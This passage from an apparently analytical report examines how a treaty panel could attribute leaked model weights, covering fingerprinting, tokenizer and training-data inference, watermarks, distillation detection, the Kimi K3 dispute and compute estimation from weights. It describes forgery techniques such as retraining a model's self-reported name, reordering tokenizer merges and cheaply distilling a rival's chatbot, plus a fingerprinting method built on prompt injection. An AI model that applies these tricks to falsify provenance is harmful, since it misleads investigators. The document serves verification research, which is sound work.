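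Published accuracy figures can also depend on who ran the test. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, describe LLMPrint, a method that searches for prompts that make a model slightly more likely to produce one of two randomly chosen words, then checks whether a suspect model favours the same words. They report high detection rates and almost no false alarms on five base models and 693 modified versions. In the Stemma team's comparison, LLMPrint recognised only 7.1 per cent of related pairs at the 1 per cent setting. Many of those pairs mixed raw prompts with chat formatting, which puts prompt-based methods at a disadvantage, but the rate was only 14.3 per cent even when both models used chat formatting. A panel should therefore measure any such method's error rates itself, under the conditions of the case.

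### The name a model gives itself

When a leaked model is asked who made it, its answer depends on the text it was trained on and any instructions it has been given. Developers usually train a chatbot on sample conversations in which it gives the right name, or put the name in hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. Without either, its answer depends on the rest of its training data. That data may include many conversations with well-known chatbots copied from the web, which may be why Moonshot's Kimi K3 called itself Claude, the name of a rival's model.

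A wrong name is therefore weak evidence against authorship. The right name is little better as evidence for it, because a forger would make sure the model gave that name. The identification test that the small model passed 95 per cent of the time includes questions such as "Which model is this?", so light tuning can evidently change how a model answers them. A checkpoint from before chat training may not give a consistent name, which would be normal for an authentic leak from the middle of a run.

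### House style

Models also differ in word choice, layout and tone. A program can learn these differences from ordinary conversations, without asking the models what they are. A model's style comes partly from the examples of good answers used in later training, and distillation passes it on, so a laboratory's model can write like one from another country.

Zhang, Li and Wang tested how easily a model's style can be changed. They trained a program to distinguish the answers of two models, then lightly tuned each model to resemble the other. After tuning, the program mistook a small model from Google, an American company, for a larger one from Alibaba, a Chinese company, in 95.2 per cent of trials, up from 0.7 per cent. In the other direction, the rate rose from 1.1 to 96.7 per cent. A more powerful detector might do better, but the accuser would have to show this with tests on deliberate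 imitations.

### Refusals and political slant

Political answers look like better evidence of a state's involvement. A model might refuse to discuss a banned protest movement, or it might describe a disputed island as the accused state's territory. Some of this behaviour comes from the first stage of training, because text written under censorship omits some subjects and describes others in official language. Developers add more through later training on approved answers and refusals.

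Some of these rules may be outside the weights, in a separate filter on the company's servers that blocks questions or deletes answers. An authentic leaked model may therefore answer questions on subjects that the same company's chatbot avoids. China has required public AI services to reflect the state's "core socialist values" since August 2023, but the rules exempt models that developers do not offer to the public, so a secret research model may never have been trained to follow them.

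Later training can remove much of the slant. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to answer questions on which the original refused or gave the Chinese government's position. Perplexity said it used about 40,000 prompts, a tiny fraction of the original training data, and reported almost no loss in reasoning ability. Perplexity only removed a slant, but there is no obvious reason why adding one should be much harder. A forger may not need to add one, because they could start with a public model from the accused state's own laboratories, which already has the expected refusals and opinions.

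No one appears to have published an error rate for identifying a model's country of origin from its political answers when someone may have tampered with the model. Even in an untouched model, a political slant might show only which market it was intended for, because a foreign company offering a chatbot in the accused state has to follow the same rules as a domestic one.

### What the presence or absence of each mark shows

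| Evidence | If the panel finds it | If the panel does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| A watermark with a key that the accused provably committed to before the leak | Strong evidence that the file contains or descends from the accused's model, unless somebody stole the key | Weak evidence, because later training may have erased the mark or the accused may not have marked this model |
| A watermark with a key supplied by the accuser | Little or nothing without independent proof of where the key came from | The accuser's account of the key is probably wrong |
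| A behavioural match with one of the accused's models | A reason to compare weights and look for a common ancestor | Moderate evidence against descent from that one model, and none about the accused's other models |
| The accused's product name | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| The accused's house style | Weak evidence, since distillation or light tuning can produce it | Weak evidence, especially for an unfinished model |
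| The accused's refusals and political slant | Weak evidence of a link to the state's laboratories, its public models or its market | Weak evidence, since filters may be separate and tuning can remove a slant |

Even the strongest result in the table cannot rule out a lawful or older model of the accused (explanation D).

The weaker signs become more useful when they conflict. If a model gives the accused's product name in English but a different company's name in Finnish, somebody may have retrained it in English and neglected other languages. The panel should ask the model about its identity and about politics in many languages, with and without the usual chat formatting. An honest developer's data could produce the same inconsistency, so the panel should treat it only as a clue to which public models to compare with the file.

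## Tokenizer, training data and traces of other models

Light fine-tuning can change a model's name, style or politics, but most of the model's abilities come from the trillions of tokens of text used in its initial training. If the panel can work out what that text contained, it can ask who had access to it and when. The tokenizer is the easiest place to start, because it is also built from a body of text and the panel can examine it without running the model.

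### How a tokenizer records letter frequencies

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. This algorithm splits a sample of text into words and each word into single characters (strictly, bytes). It counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. Suppose the sample contains only "the" four times, "then" twice and "hen" three times.

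| Step | Counts of neighbouring pairs | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h+e 9, t+h 6, e+n 5 | he |
| 2 | t+he 6, he+n 5 | the |
| 3 | he+n 3, the+n 2 | hen |
| 4 | the+n 2 | then |

The tokenizer stores these merges in order because it must apply them in that order to new text. If the sample had contained "hen" five times, he+n would have had a count of 7 at step 2 and been merged instead of t+he. Someone who has only the list of merges can therefore tell that "the" was at least as common as "hen" in the sample. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a combination rare in prose but very common in computer code.

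Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this in *Data Mixture Inference* to estimate how much of each language or type of text a tokenizer's sample contained. To illustrate, the invented figures below give the number of times each pair occurs per thousand pairs in English and in French.

| Pair | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 0 |
| es | 10 | 30 |
| in | 20 | 10 |

Suppose that, per unit of text, "th" appears 30 times in the English part of a tokenizer's sample and never in the rest, "es" appears 10 times in the English and 30 in the rest, and "in" appears 20 times in the English and 10 in the rest. Let α be the English share of the sample. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, "th" was at least as frequent as "es", so 30α ≥ 10α + 30(1 − α) and α is at least 0.6. If it merged "es" second, "es" was at least as frequent as "in", so 10α + 30(1 − α) ≥ 20α + 10(1 − α) and α is at most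 about 0.67. Later merges can narrow this range further.

A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each one was the most frequent pair in the training data at that step. Hayase and colleagues apply the merges one at a time to their own samples of each language and record the resulting inequalities. Their samples differ from the developer's, so some of the inequalities will conflict. They therefore let each inequality fail by some amount and use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, to find the mixture of languages with the smallest total failure. The calculation takes up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

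The method for estimating a tokenizer's training mixture was tested on 100 tokenizers in each of several settings, all trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error in a language's share was about 0.015 percentage points. With five sources such as books, web pages and scientific papers, it was about 1.3 points, because these sources share most of their vocabulary. The method also depends on suitable comparison samples. When the tokenizers were trained on web text in ten languages but the comparison samples came from Wikipedia, the error rose to about 1.7 points.

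For released tokenizers, the method estimated that GPT-2's sample was 99 per cent English and GPT-3.5's was 63 per cent code. Non-English text made up an estimated 39 per cent of GPT-4o's sample, across at least 68 languages, and 47 per cent of Mistral NeMo's. These estimates mostly agree with what the developers have said about their models.

### Copied and mismatched tokenizers

A large share of the accused state's language in a tokenizer may not point to that state, because developers often copy tokenizers whole. OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, and several independent projects have adopted the one made for GPT-NeoX, an open model. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with all 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and adds 27,744 of its own. An investigator who analysed the full list would mostly be measuring the text sample OpenAI used, so Hayase and colleagues analysed only the added merges.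 They estimated that 48 per cent of the text behind those merges was in languages other than English.

Even an original tokenizer may have been trained on different text from the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5 per cent of the training data for the first Llama. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23 per cent of the training data for its tokenizer, and suggested that Meta built the tokenizer from a separate, book-heavy collection.

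Identical merge lists show that one developer copied from another or that both copied from a third, because the order of merges is so sensitive to the text sample used to build the tokenizer that long lists would not match by chance. If the tokenizer is public, a match proves only that someone downloaded it. A match with a tokenizer that the accused has never released would be much stronger evidence, though a thief could have copied that too.

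A forger can also alter part of the evidence by reordering the tokenizer's merge list. Swapping two merges that never compete for the same letters, such as "th" and "in" in most words, doesn't change how the tokenizer splits text. The model would behave exactly as before, but the list would suggest a different mix of training data. Replacing the whole tokenizer is harder because the forger would have to train new rows for the model's embedding table.

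The same table can show where the tokenizer's sample and the model's training text differed. A token's input row changes mainly when the token occurs in the training text. If the token almost never occurs, the row stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training program steadily reduces unused weights. The panel can list such rows in minutes and look up their tokens. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's tokenizer and the name of a Reddit user who posted frequently in a counting forum. The name evidently appeared often enough in the tokenizer's sample to be made a token, but so rarely in GPT-3's training text that the model could not reliably repeat it.

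Tokens that the model rarely saw in training are evidence of what text was used to build the tokenizer but was missing from the model's training data. A token for a recently coined product name shows that the tokenizer was built no earlier than the name was coined. Neither kind of token identifies the maker unless it contains something private, such as the name of an internal database.

### Dating a model by what it knows

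A model cannot reliably give the results of unpredictable events before they happen. If the leaked model reliably gives such results for last March, somebody trained it on text from March or later. This matters for the fourth claim in the accusation, that the training took place after the rule came into force. A dated hash of the file gives the latest possible date for the end of training, and the most recent events whose results the model reliably gives can provide the earliest.

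To estimate the model's knowledge cutoff, the panel should write questions about minor events with unguessable outcomes, such as the scores of second-division football matches, and sort them by month. With 50 four-option questions for a month, random guessing would get about 12 right, and would get 25 or more right only about once in 8,000 tries. The panel should also test the questions on older models with known dates, in case some answers are easier to guess than they look. Asking the model for its cutoff would be pointless, because developers train models to give an answer and a forger can do the same.

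The last month for which a model answers questions accurately is usually earlier than the end of its training. People keep writing about an event for years, so any collection of text contains relatively little about the most recent months. The panel should expect the scores to decline gradually and should treat a lack of recent knowledge as weak evidence that a model is old. A developer could also make a new model look old by removing all text after a chosen date from its training data.

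The opposite forgery is more dangerous for the accused. Under explanation D, somebody has stolen an old, lawful model and wants to make it look new. Training a model of 200 billion weights on a billion tokens of recent news would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about an eighth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires an advance report. The model would then answer simple questions about recent events correctly. Such answers are evidence of some recent training, but the panel has to establish separately whether that training was the large run or a small update.

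### Memorised passages and membership tests

Language models can store some passages word for word, especially those that occurred many times in training. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was given a geometry problem from a 2025 American school mathematics contest. In the team's reconstruction of its reasoning, which may not be exact, the model began by noting that this was a known contest problem and gave the answer, 468, before doing any calculation. If the model remembered the answer, its training must have continued after the contest. But contest problems are available to everyone, so remembering one would not be evidence of who trained the model.

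If a model cannot recite a passage, the panel could still use a membership test, which tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data. Most tests measure how well the model predicts the text, on the assumption that models better predict text they were trained on. Simple sentences can also be easy to predict, so the test needs a standard of comparison. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many such tests did little better than guessing when developers had removed duplicates from the training data, as they commonly do.

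In a small experiment described in *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) trained some models on another model's written reasoning and others on plain answers, then tried to tell from one example at a time whether a model had learned from the reasoning. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of examples, their three measures correctly flagged only 7 to 10 per cent. When they combined the evidence from 500 examples, they separated the two groups of models perfectly. The panel should therefore ignore claims about a single document and ask whether the model learned from a large collection.

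A membership test identifies text that a model was trained on. The result can date the model only if the text has a reliable date, and can suggest who trained the model only if few organisations had the text.

### Texts seeded to be found later

Membership tests are much more reliable if someone prepares for them. A publisher can generate 1,000 random strings of the same length, pick one at random to put on its website and keep the other 999 secret. Because the choice was random, a model that never trained on the published string has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than all the others. However, a string that appears once in trillions of tokens may leave no measurable trace, and a developer who removes gibberish from the data will delete it.

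A mark spread thinly through a large amount of normal text is harder to remove. A chatbot's developer can use a secret key to steer the model's choices among suitable words, with no visible effect on the text. A model trained on enough of that text picks up the same slight preferences. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that compares the suspect model's answers with texts written under the real key and under decoy keys. If the suspect model learned from the marked text, its answers should most closely match the texts written under the real key.

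Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 models on the marked output of a 14-billion-weight model derived from DeepSeek-R1. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, they detected 79 per cent of these models when the mark depended on short sequences of words and 45 per cent when it depended on longer ones. An earlier method detected 29 and 1.3 per cent respectively. The mark survived quantization, pruning and reinforcement learning. Further training on unmarked text made it harder to detect from the model's answers, but it remained easy to find in the weights, which a treaty panel would have.

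According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic puts such watermarks in the text of Claude models released since August 2026. If the leaked model carried that mark, the panel would know that its training included text from one of those Claude models and ended after that Claude model became available, but not who had collected the text.

### Private data of the accused

If the leaked model can complete long passages from an unpublished report by the accused state's energy ministry, that doesn't prove the state trained it. Outsiders should never have had the report, but spies and hackers often steal government documents. A forger with a few thousand stolen pages can train a finished model on them repeatedly, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

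The panel can compare how many of a ministry's documents the model can answer questions about with how many it can recite. If the ministry had supplied its whole archive for training, the model could probably answer some questions about thousands of routine documents but recite very few of them. A model that recites forty striking documents perfectly and can't answer questions about anything else in the archive looks more like the result of a small, repetitive training run. The panel could also check whether all the documents come from one office or predate a known theft from the accused.

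The answers to these questions would be useful but not conclusive. A patient forger with a large stolen archive could produce the broad pattern, and an honest developer could have given extra weight to a few important reports. The panel would also need the accused to confirm that the documents are authentic, which it may refuse to do. The accuser has to explain how it knew which passages to try, because if its own intelligence service already had the documents, it could have planted them.

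Private data does not help rule out explanation D, because under that explanation the documents would be authentic and the model would have learned them as the accuser says.

### Finding the teacher of a distilled model

In distillation, one model (the student) is trained on text written by another (the teacher). The independence tests on weights cannot detect this, but two methods published in 2026 look for signs of the teacher in the student's predictions.

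*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. The method collects answers from several possible teachers, which are models whose outputs the suspect may have been trained on. For each answer, it calculates the average negative logarithm of the probability that the suspect gives to each token, and does the same for the earlier version. The score is the drop in this average from the earlier version to the suspect.

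| Author of the text | Earlier version's surprise | Suspect's surprise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Model Q | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

P is more likely than Q to be the teacher, because the suspect's predictions have improved far more on P's text than on Q's since the earlier version. The suspect still predicts Q's text better than P's, which would suggest Q in a simple comparison, but the earlier version already predicted Q's text well.

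Rawat and colleagues trained small student models on the output of three teacher models and kept the 19 students that improved. Their method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. A test based on the student's perplexity alone was right for 29 per cent of one teacher's students and none of the other teachers' students. Their method also correctly identified the teacher, from ten candidates, of seven public models trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. Both experiments assumed that each student had only one teacher and that it was among the candidates.

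An accusation requires a harder test because the true teacher may not be on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore required the top candidate to lead the runner-up by a minimum margin. When they calibrated this margin on students of other teachers, as a panel usually would, and removed the true teacher from the list, the test wrongly identified one of the remaining candidates as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. When the calibration set included students of the same teacher, the test made no false identifications in the 19 cases, but it still missed six students when the true teacher was on the list.

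The method also has two requirements that a leaked file may not meet. The first is a suitable earlier version of the student model. In a trial with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher of a chat-tuned student, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero when an untuned earlier version replaced the chat-tuned one. If the leaked model was built from a public one, a panel could use that, but a model trained from scratch may have no known related models. The second requirement is the teacher's full reasoning, the working that some models write before they answer. Rawat and colleagues identified none of DeepSeek-R1's students when they used only its final answers. Many companies now hide their models' reasoning from customers.

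A panel could easily misread these scores. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the closest candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and a model from Alibaba, but Rawat and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-OSS was distilled from these Chinese models. They had no good earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison and used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, instead. They also suspect that both Chinese models were distilled from an older OpenAI model, o1, which was among the top candidates for DeepSeek-R1. One of the paper's six authors works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation. The paper presents all these results as preliminary.

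Chen and Du's test requires no earlier version of the suspect and gives a p-value. The investigator trains two groups of stand-ins, called shadow models, on the same questions, one group with the teacher's reasoning and the other with reference answers. The investigator then measures how well each group predicts the teacher's reasoning and checks which group the suspect resembles. With 50 shadow models in each group, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones.

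With 50 independent shadow models, the smallest p-value this test can give is about 0.02, which is weak evidence for a decision on sanctions. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 shadow models. That is feasible for the 3-billion-weight models in the study, but a panel could hardly train hundreds of copies of a 200-billion-weight model. Chen and Du also assume that the investigator knows some of the questions used in the distillation and follows the same training procedure as the suspect model's developer. None of the innocent models they tested had been trained on a different chatbot's reasoning, the case most likely to cause a false alarm in practice.

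### A cheap family resemblance

A forger can make a planted model resemble the accused's public models by distillation, which means training it on their output. The forger can collect that output as an ordinary customer of the accused's chatbot, or without an account if the chatbot's weights are public. The planted model will then share some of the chatbot's phrasing and habits of reasoning, and a detection test may correctly identify the chatbot as the model it was distilled from.

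The text costs very little. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports a cost of $1,661.63 for 12,865 examples of written-out reasoning from Claude Opus 5, or about 13 cents each. In one experiment, Rawat and colleagues could identify the true teacher after a student had trained on 32 examples, which would cost about four dollars at that price. Their student had 1.5 billion weights, and a larger model or a subtler test might require more examples, but even a hundred thousand would cost about $13,000.

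An honest laboratory in the accused state might well distil its own public chatbot too. Correctly identifying the teacher model therefore does little to show whether the weights are a true leak, a third party's model or a lawful model from the accused state.

### The Kimi K3 dispute

In July 2026 the United States government publicly accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an American model to train Kimi K3, the open model whose files an earlier section used as an example. The dispute was over the text used to train K3, and nobody disputed that Moonshot had made the model.

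In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale" distillation of its Claude models. It said Moonshot had used fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Moonshot released a preview of K3 on 16 July, and people soon shared a screenshot in which it called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

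On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". Fable was Anthropic's newest model. According to NDTV, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, which switched access methods to avoid detection. He also alleged the company had acquired servers with NVIDIA's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. He said the government had information to support the charge but did not publish it with the post. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the alleged distillation a heist.

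Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless". Some objected to the lack of evidence. Others argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so distillation would not be theft even if it had happened.

The most specific objection was about timing. According to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留* (2026), Fable became public only on 1 July, 15 days before K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically in a personal post, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot had been evaluating K3 internally since April or May. Moonshot itself had not responded when NDTV reported the accusation. The Chinese government had already dismissed similar claims as groundless.

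The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable's output played a part in K3's first and longest stage of training, unless Moonshot had access before the public release. The timing is a much weaker argument against its use in a short final stage, because the small student models in Rawat and colleagues' study improved after training on about a thousand examples, which a company could collect in a day. The timing is also irrelevant to the older Claude models named in Anthropic's February complaint.

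Panfilov and colleagues later published a technical comparison. They gave K3 the first 1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on a problem, sometimes only four or five tokens, and let K3 continue. They measured how many words and short phrases K3's final answer shared with the beginning of Opus's answer. As a control, they did the same with Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. They used 30 difficult exam questions, half of them in science and mathematics.

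| Model and subject | Overlap with Opus, without the opening words | With the opening words |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3, other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling, science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling, other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

K3's overlap rose on 29 of the 30 questions, while Inkling's hardly changed. To test whether K3 simply imitates whatever it is given, Panfilov and colleagues gave it the opening words of Inkling's reasoning and found no significant shift towards Inkling. In other tests, K3 and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, predicted text from Opus and from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol much better than Inkling or a DeepSeek model did.

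The evidence here is the change in overlap, since the overlap itself proves little. On science and mathematics questions, K3's unprompted answers had an overlap of 0.337 with Inkling's, higher than its overlap with Opus even after the opening words. Panfilov and colleagues write that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". The set of questions was small and skewed towards benchmarks, the reconstructed reasoning may contain errors, and they could not control how every company ran its model. The Indian Express, which puts the wider comparison at 90 questions, also reported that it was not conclusive proof. K3 could have learned Claude's habits from text that other people had generated and published. The comparison used Opus and Sol, so no result could have confirmed Kratsios's claim about Fable.

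On 9 September, Moon (2026) reported in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* that the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA had joined the accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies distilled American models. China's commerce ministry replied that such charges had no "factual or legal" basis and threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to suppress Chinese AI companies.

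Anthropic then published a more detailed report, which The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* summarises. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts, most of them linked to Singapore and Japan, to reach Claude. In one recorded case, Moonshot had forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's users, mostly to Opus models, and passed off the answers as Kimi's own. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot had then used the answers to train Kimi.

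If this is true, it complicates the earlier evidence. K3's weights were not yet public when it called itself Claude in July, so people were testing it through an online service. Some of those answers might have come from Claude itself and would then show nothing about K3's training. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by running K3 through Fireworks, a separate hosting company. A treaty panel can avoid it by running the weights on its own machines.

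Nobody appears to have published a reference-based test of K3 that settles the matter. Moonshot's earlier Kimi models could be the comparison, but the test works best with the teacher's full reasoning, and only Anthropic has the exact text. Anthropic's account records could be better evidence than anything in the weights, because they might show which answers Moonshot received and when. Because Anthropic is also the accuser, an independent investigator would have to examine the records, confirm that the accounts belonged to Moonshot, and find evidence that Moonshot trained on the answers rather than only passing them to Kimi's users.

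## Estimating training compute from the weights

To test the charge that the run used five times the permitted compute, the panel must estimate the training compute. The standard estimate multiplies the model's size by the amount of text it processed during training, but the panel can determine only the size from the file.

### Six operations per weight per token

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive the estimate by counting operations. When a model processes a token, it multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. In training, the program then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic again. The total is six operations per weight per token, or

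C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights that process each token, and D is the number of tokens, counting repeats. If the scenario's file holds 200 billion weights and every token uses all of them, training on 4.2 trillion tokens takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times the limit in the MIRI draft.

The rule is accurate enough for this purpose. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10²³. The rule leaves out the computation that compares each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of text the model processes at once. In a standard design, the omitted computation equals the amount the rule counts when that length reaches 12 times the model's width. For a model as wide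 as Kimi K3 (7,168), that would be about 86,000 tokens, and developers do most of their training on much shorter stretches. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that was trained on 17.5 trillion tokens in stretches of about 8,000 tokens and 0.57 trillion in longer ones.

Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) bases its compute budget on an assumed run of about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (a round figure chosen for illustration), the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A panel could use this method to check the accused's records, but could not apply it to a weights file alone.

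### Which weights to count

A mixture-of-experts model doesn't use most of its weights for any given token, so N has to be the number of active weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active.

The panel could work out most of this from the shapes of the tensors. Each of K3's experts has three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, about 33 million in total. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts account for 2.7 trillion weights. The model uses 16 experts per layer for each token, or about 49 billion active weights. Another 55 billion active weights are in attention and other parts that every token uses. The number 16 is a setting that the panel cannot read from the shapes. Somebody who changed the setting to 8 would lower the apparent active count to 80 billion and the compute estimate by 23 per cent. The panel can detect this by trying different values,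 as it would for other settings.

An accuser who used the total number of weights instead of the active number would greatly overestimate the training compute. The AliceAI model has 80 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active. Its main training stage comes to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP using the active count, well below the MIRI draft's limit for a run, but 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the total, more than eight times the limit.

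### A range for Kimi K3

Moonshot's description of K3, published with the weights, does not give the number of training tokens, so an outside estimate has to use token counts from comparable models. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on K3's predecessor, gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the first stage of training, which would put K3 at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The AliceAI model uses K3's new attention design, and the 17.5 trillion tokens of its main stage would put K3 at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the upper end, *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) cites a small Liquid AI model trained on 28 trillion tokens, which would put K3 at 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

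A reasonable range for K3's first stage is therefore about 1.0 to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though the true figure could lie outside it. K3 would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the lowest proposed limit apart from the MIRI draft's, at 16.0 trillion training tokens, only 3 per cent more than K2 had. Even with all of K3's weights, an outsider therefore cannot tell whether K3 exceeded that limit.

Other limits would be easier to apply. K3 would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ after 1.6 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the number used to train K2, and would pass 10²⁶ only after 160 trillion. A panel may not need a precise figure for D if the limit is far from the plausible range of training compute.

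Assuming that the developer divided its computation efficiently between model size and training data does not reliably narrow the range, because few developers now follow either of two published recommendations for doing so. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trained their own model, Chinchilla, on 20 tokens per weight.

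| Model | Active weights | Training tokens in the main stage | Tokens per active weight | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| AliceAI | 3 billion | 17.5 trillion | 5,800 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Liquid AI's LFM-2.5-1.2B | 1.2 billion | 28 trillion | 23,000 | 2.0 × 10²³ |

A small model trained past the efficient amount is cheaper to run, and a company with many customers saves more on running it than it spends on the extra training. At Chinchilla's ratio, K3 would have trained on only 2.1 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of the low estimate above.

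### Working back from the model's loss

A model trained on more text usually predicts text better, so the panel might try to infer D from the quality of the predictions. The usual measure is the loss, the same average surprise per token that the search for a distilled model's teacher relies on. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final losses of their models to the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second shrinks as the model gets larger and the third as it sees more data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Anyone who knows N and has measured L can rearrange the formula to get

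D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

Compute is hard to estimate this way for a modern model because the third term is already tiny. For a model with 100 billion weights, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on 30 trillion takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an agreement with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow the first run and prohibit the second. Yet doubling the training data lowers the third term only from 0.084 to 0.069, which reduces the predicted loss by 0.015.

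Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data they recovered from one of the original charts. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. These values make the difference even smaller.

| Predicted loss for 100 billion weights | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens (9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 1.848 | 1.921 |
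| 30 trillion tokens (1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 1.833 | 1.914 |
| Difference | 0.015 | 0.007 |

At 15 trillion tokens, the losses predicted by the two sets of constants differ by 0.073, five times the difference the panel would be trying to measure. If the refit were exactly right and the panel used the original constants, the panel would mistake 15 trillion tokens for 1.6 trillion. It would estimate the run at 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, just inside the MIRI draft's limit, when the true figure was nine times the limit. Rounding also matters, because an exponent of 0.284 rounds to 0.28 but gives a predicted loss 0.010 lower at 15 trillion tokens.

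Both fits also come from models far smaller than the one in question. The largest in the original experiments had about 16 billion weights, and none was trained on more than 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the lower token count here. The models were dense, meaning every weight was used for every token, so it is unclear whether N for a model like K3 should be 104 billion, 2.8 trillion or something in between.

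Differences between developers' models are another source of error. Kaplan and colleagues found that two models of equal size but very different shape, one with 6 wide layers and the other with 48 narrower ones, had losses within 3 per cent of each other. They took this as a sign that shape hardly matters, which is true for designing models but not for estimating training data from the loss. Three per cent of 1.848 is 0.055, and an error of that size in either direction could move the original formula's estimate for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens to anywhere from 2.5 trillion to about 700 trillion.

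The tokenizer can matter more, because one that packs 5 per cent more text into each token raises the loss per token by roughly 5 per cent, or 0.09, even if the model predicts the text equally well. The panel has the tokenizer and can correct for this. Kaplan and colleagues report that testing a model on a different kind of text from its training text also adds a roughly constant amount to the loss. The panel can't correct for that amount because it hasn't seen the leaked model's training data. Chat training usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the panel can't tell by how much unless the leak includes a checkpoint from before chat training.

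The panel could get better constants than the published ones by training a series of small models with the leaked model's design and fitting the formula to them. It would still have to guess the training data and extrapolate a long way. Even the much larger gap alleged in the scenario would be hard to establish. A dense model of 200 billion weights reaches 10²⁴ FLOP at 0.83 trillion tokens and five times that at 4.2 trillion. The predicted losses differ by 0.068 on the original constants and 0.040 on the refit, which is about the size of the error from shape alone. Loss can therefore support a claim that a model had a great deal of training, but not show whether the run was above or below a nearby limit.

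### What the weights retain of the training settings

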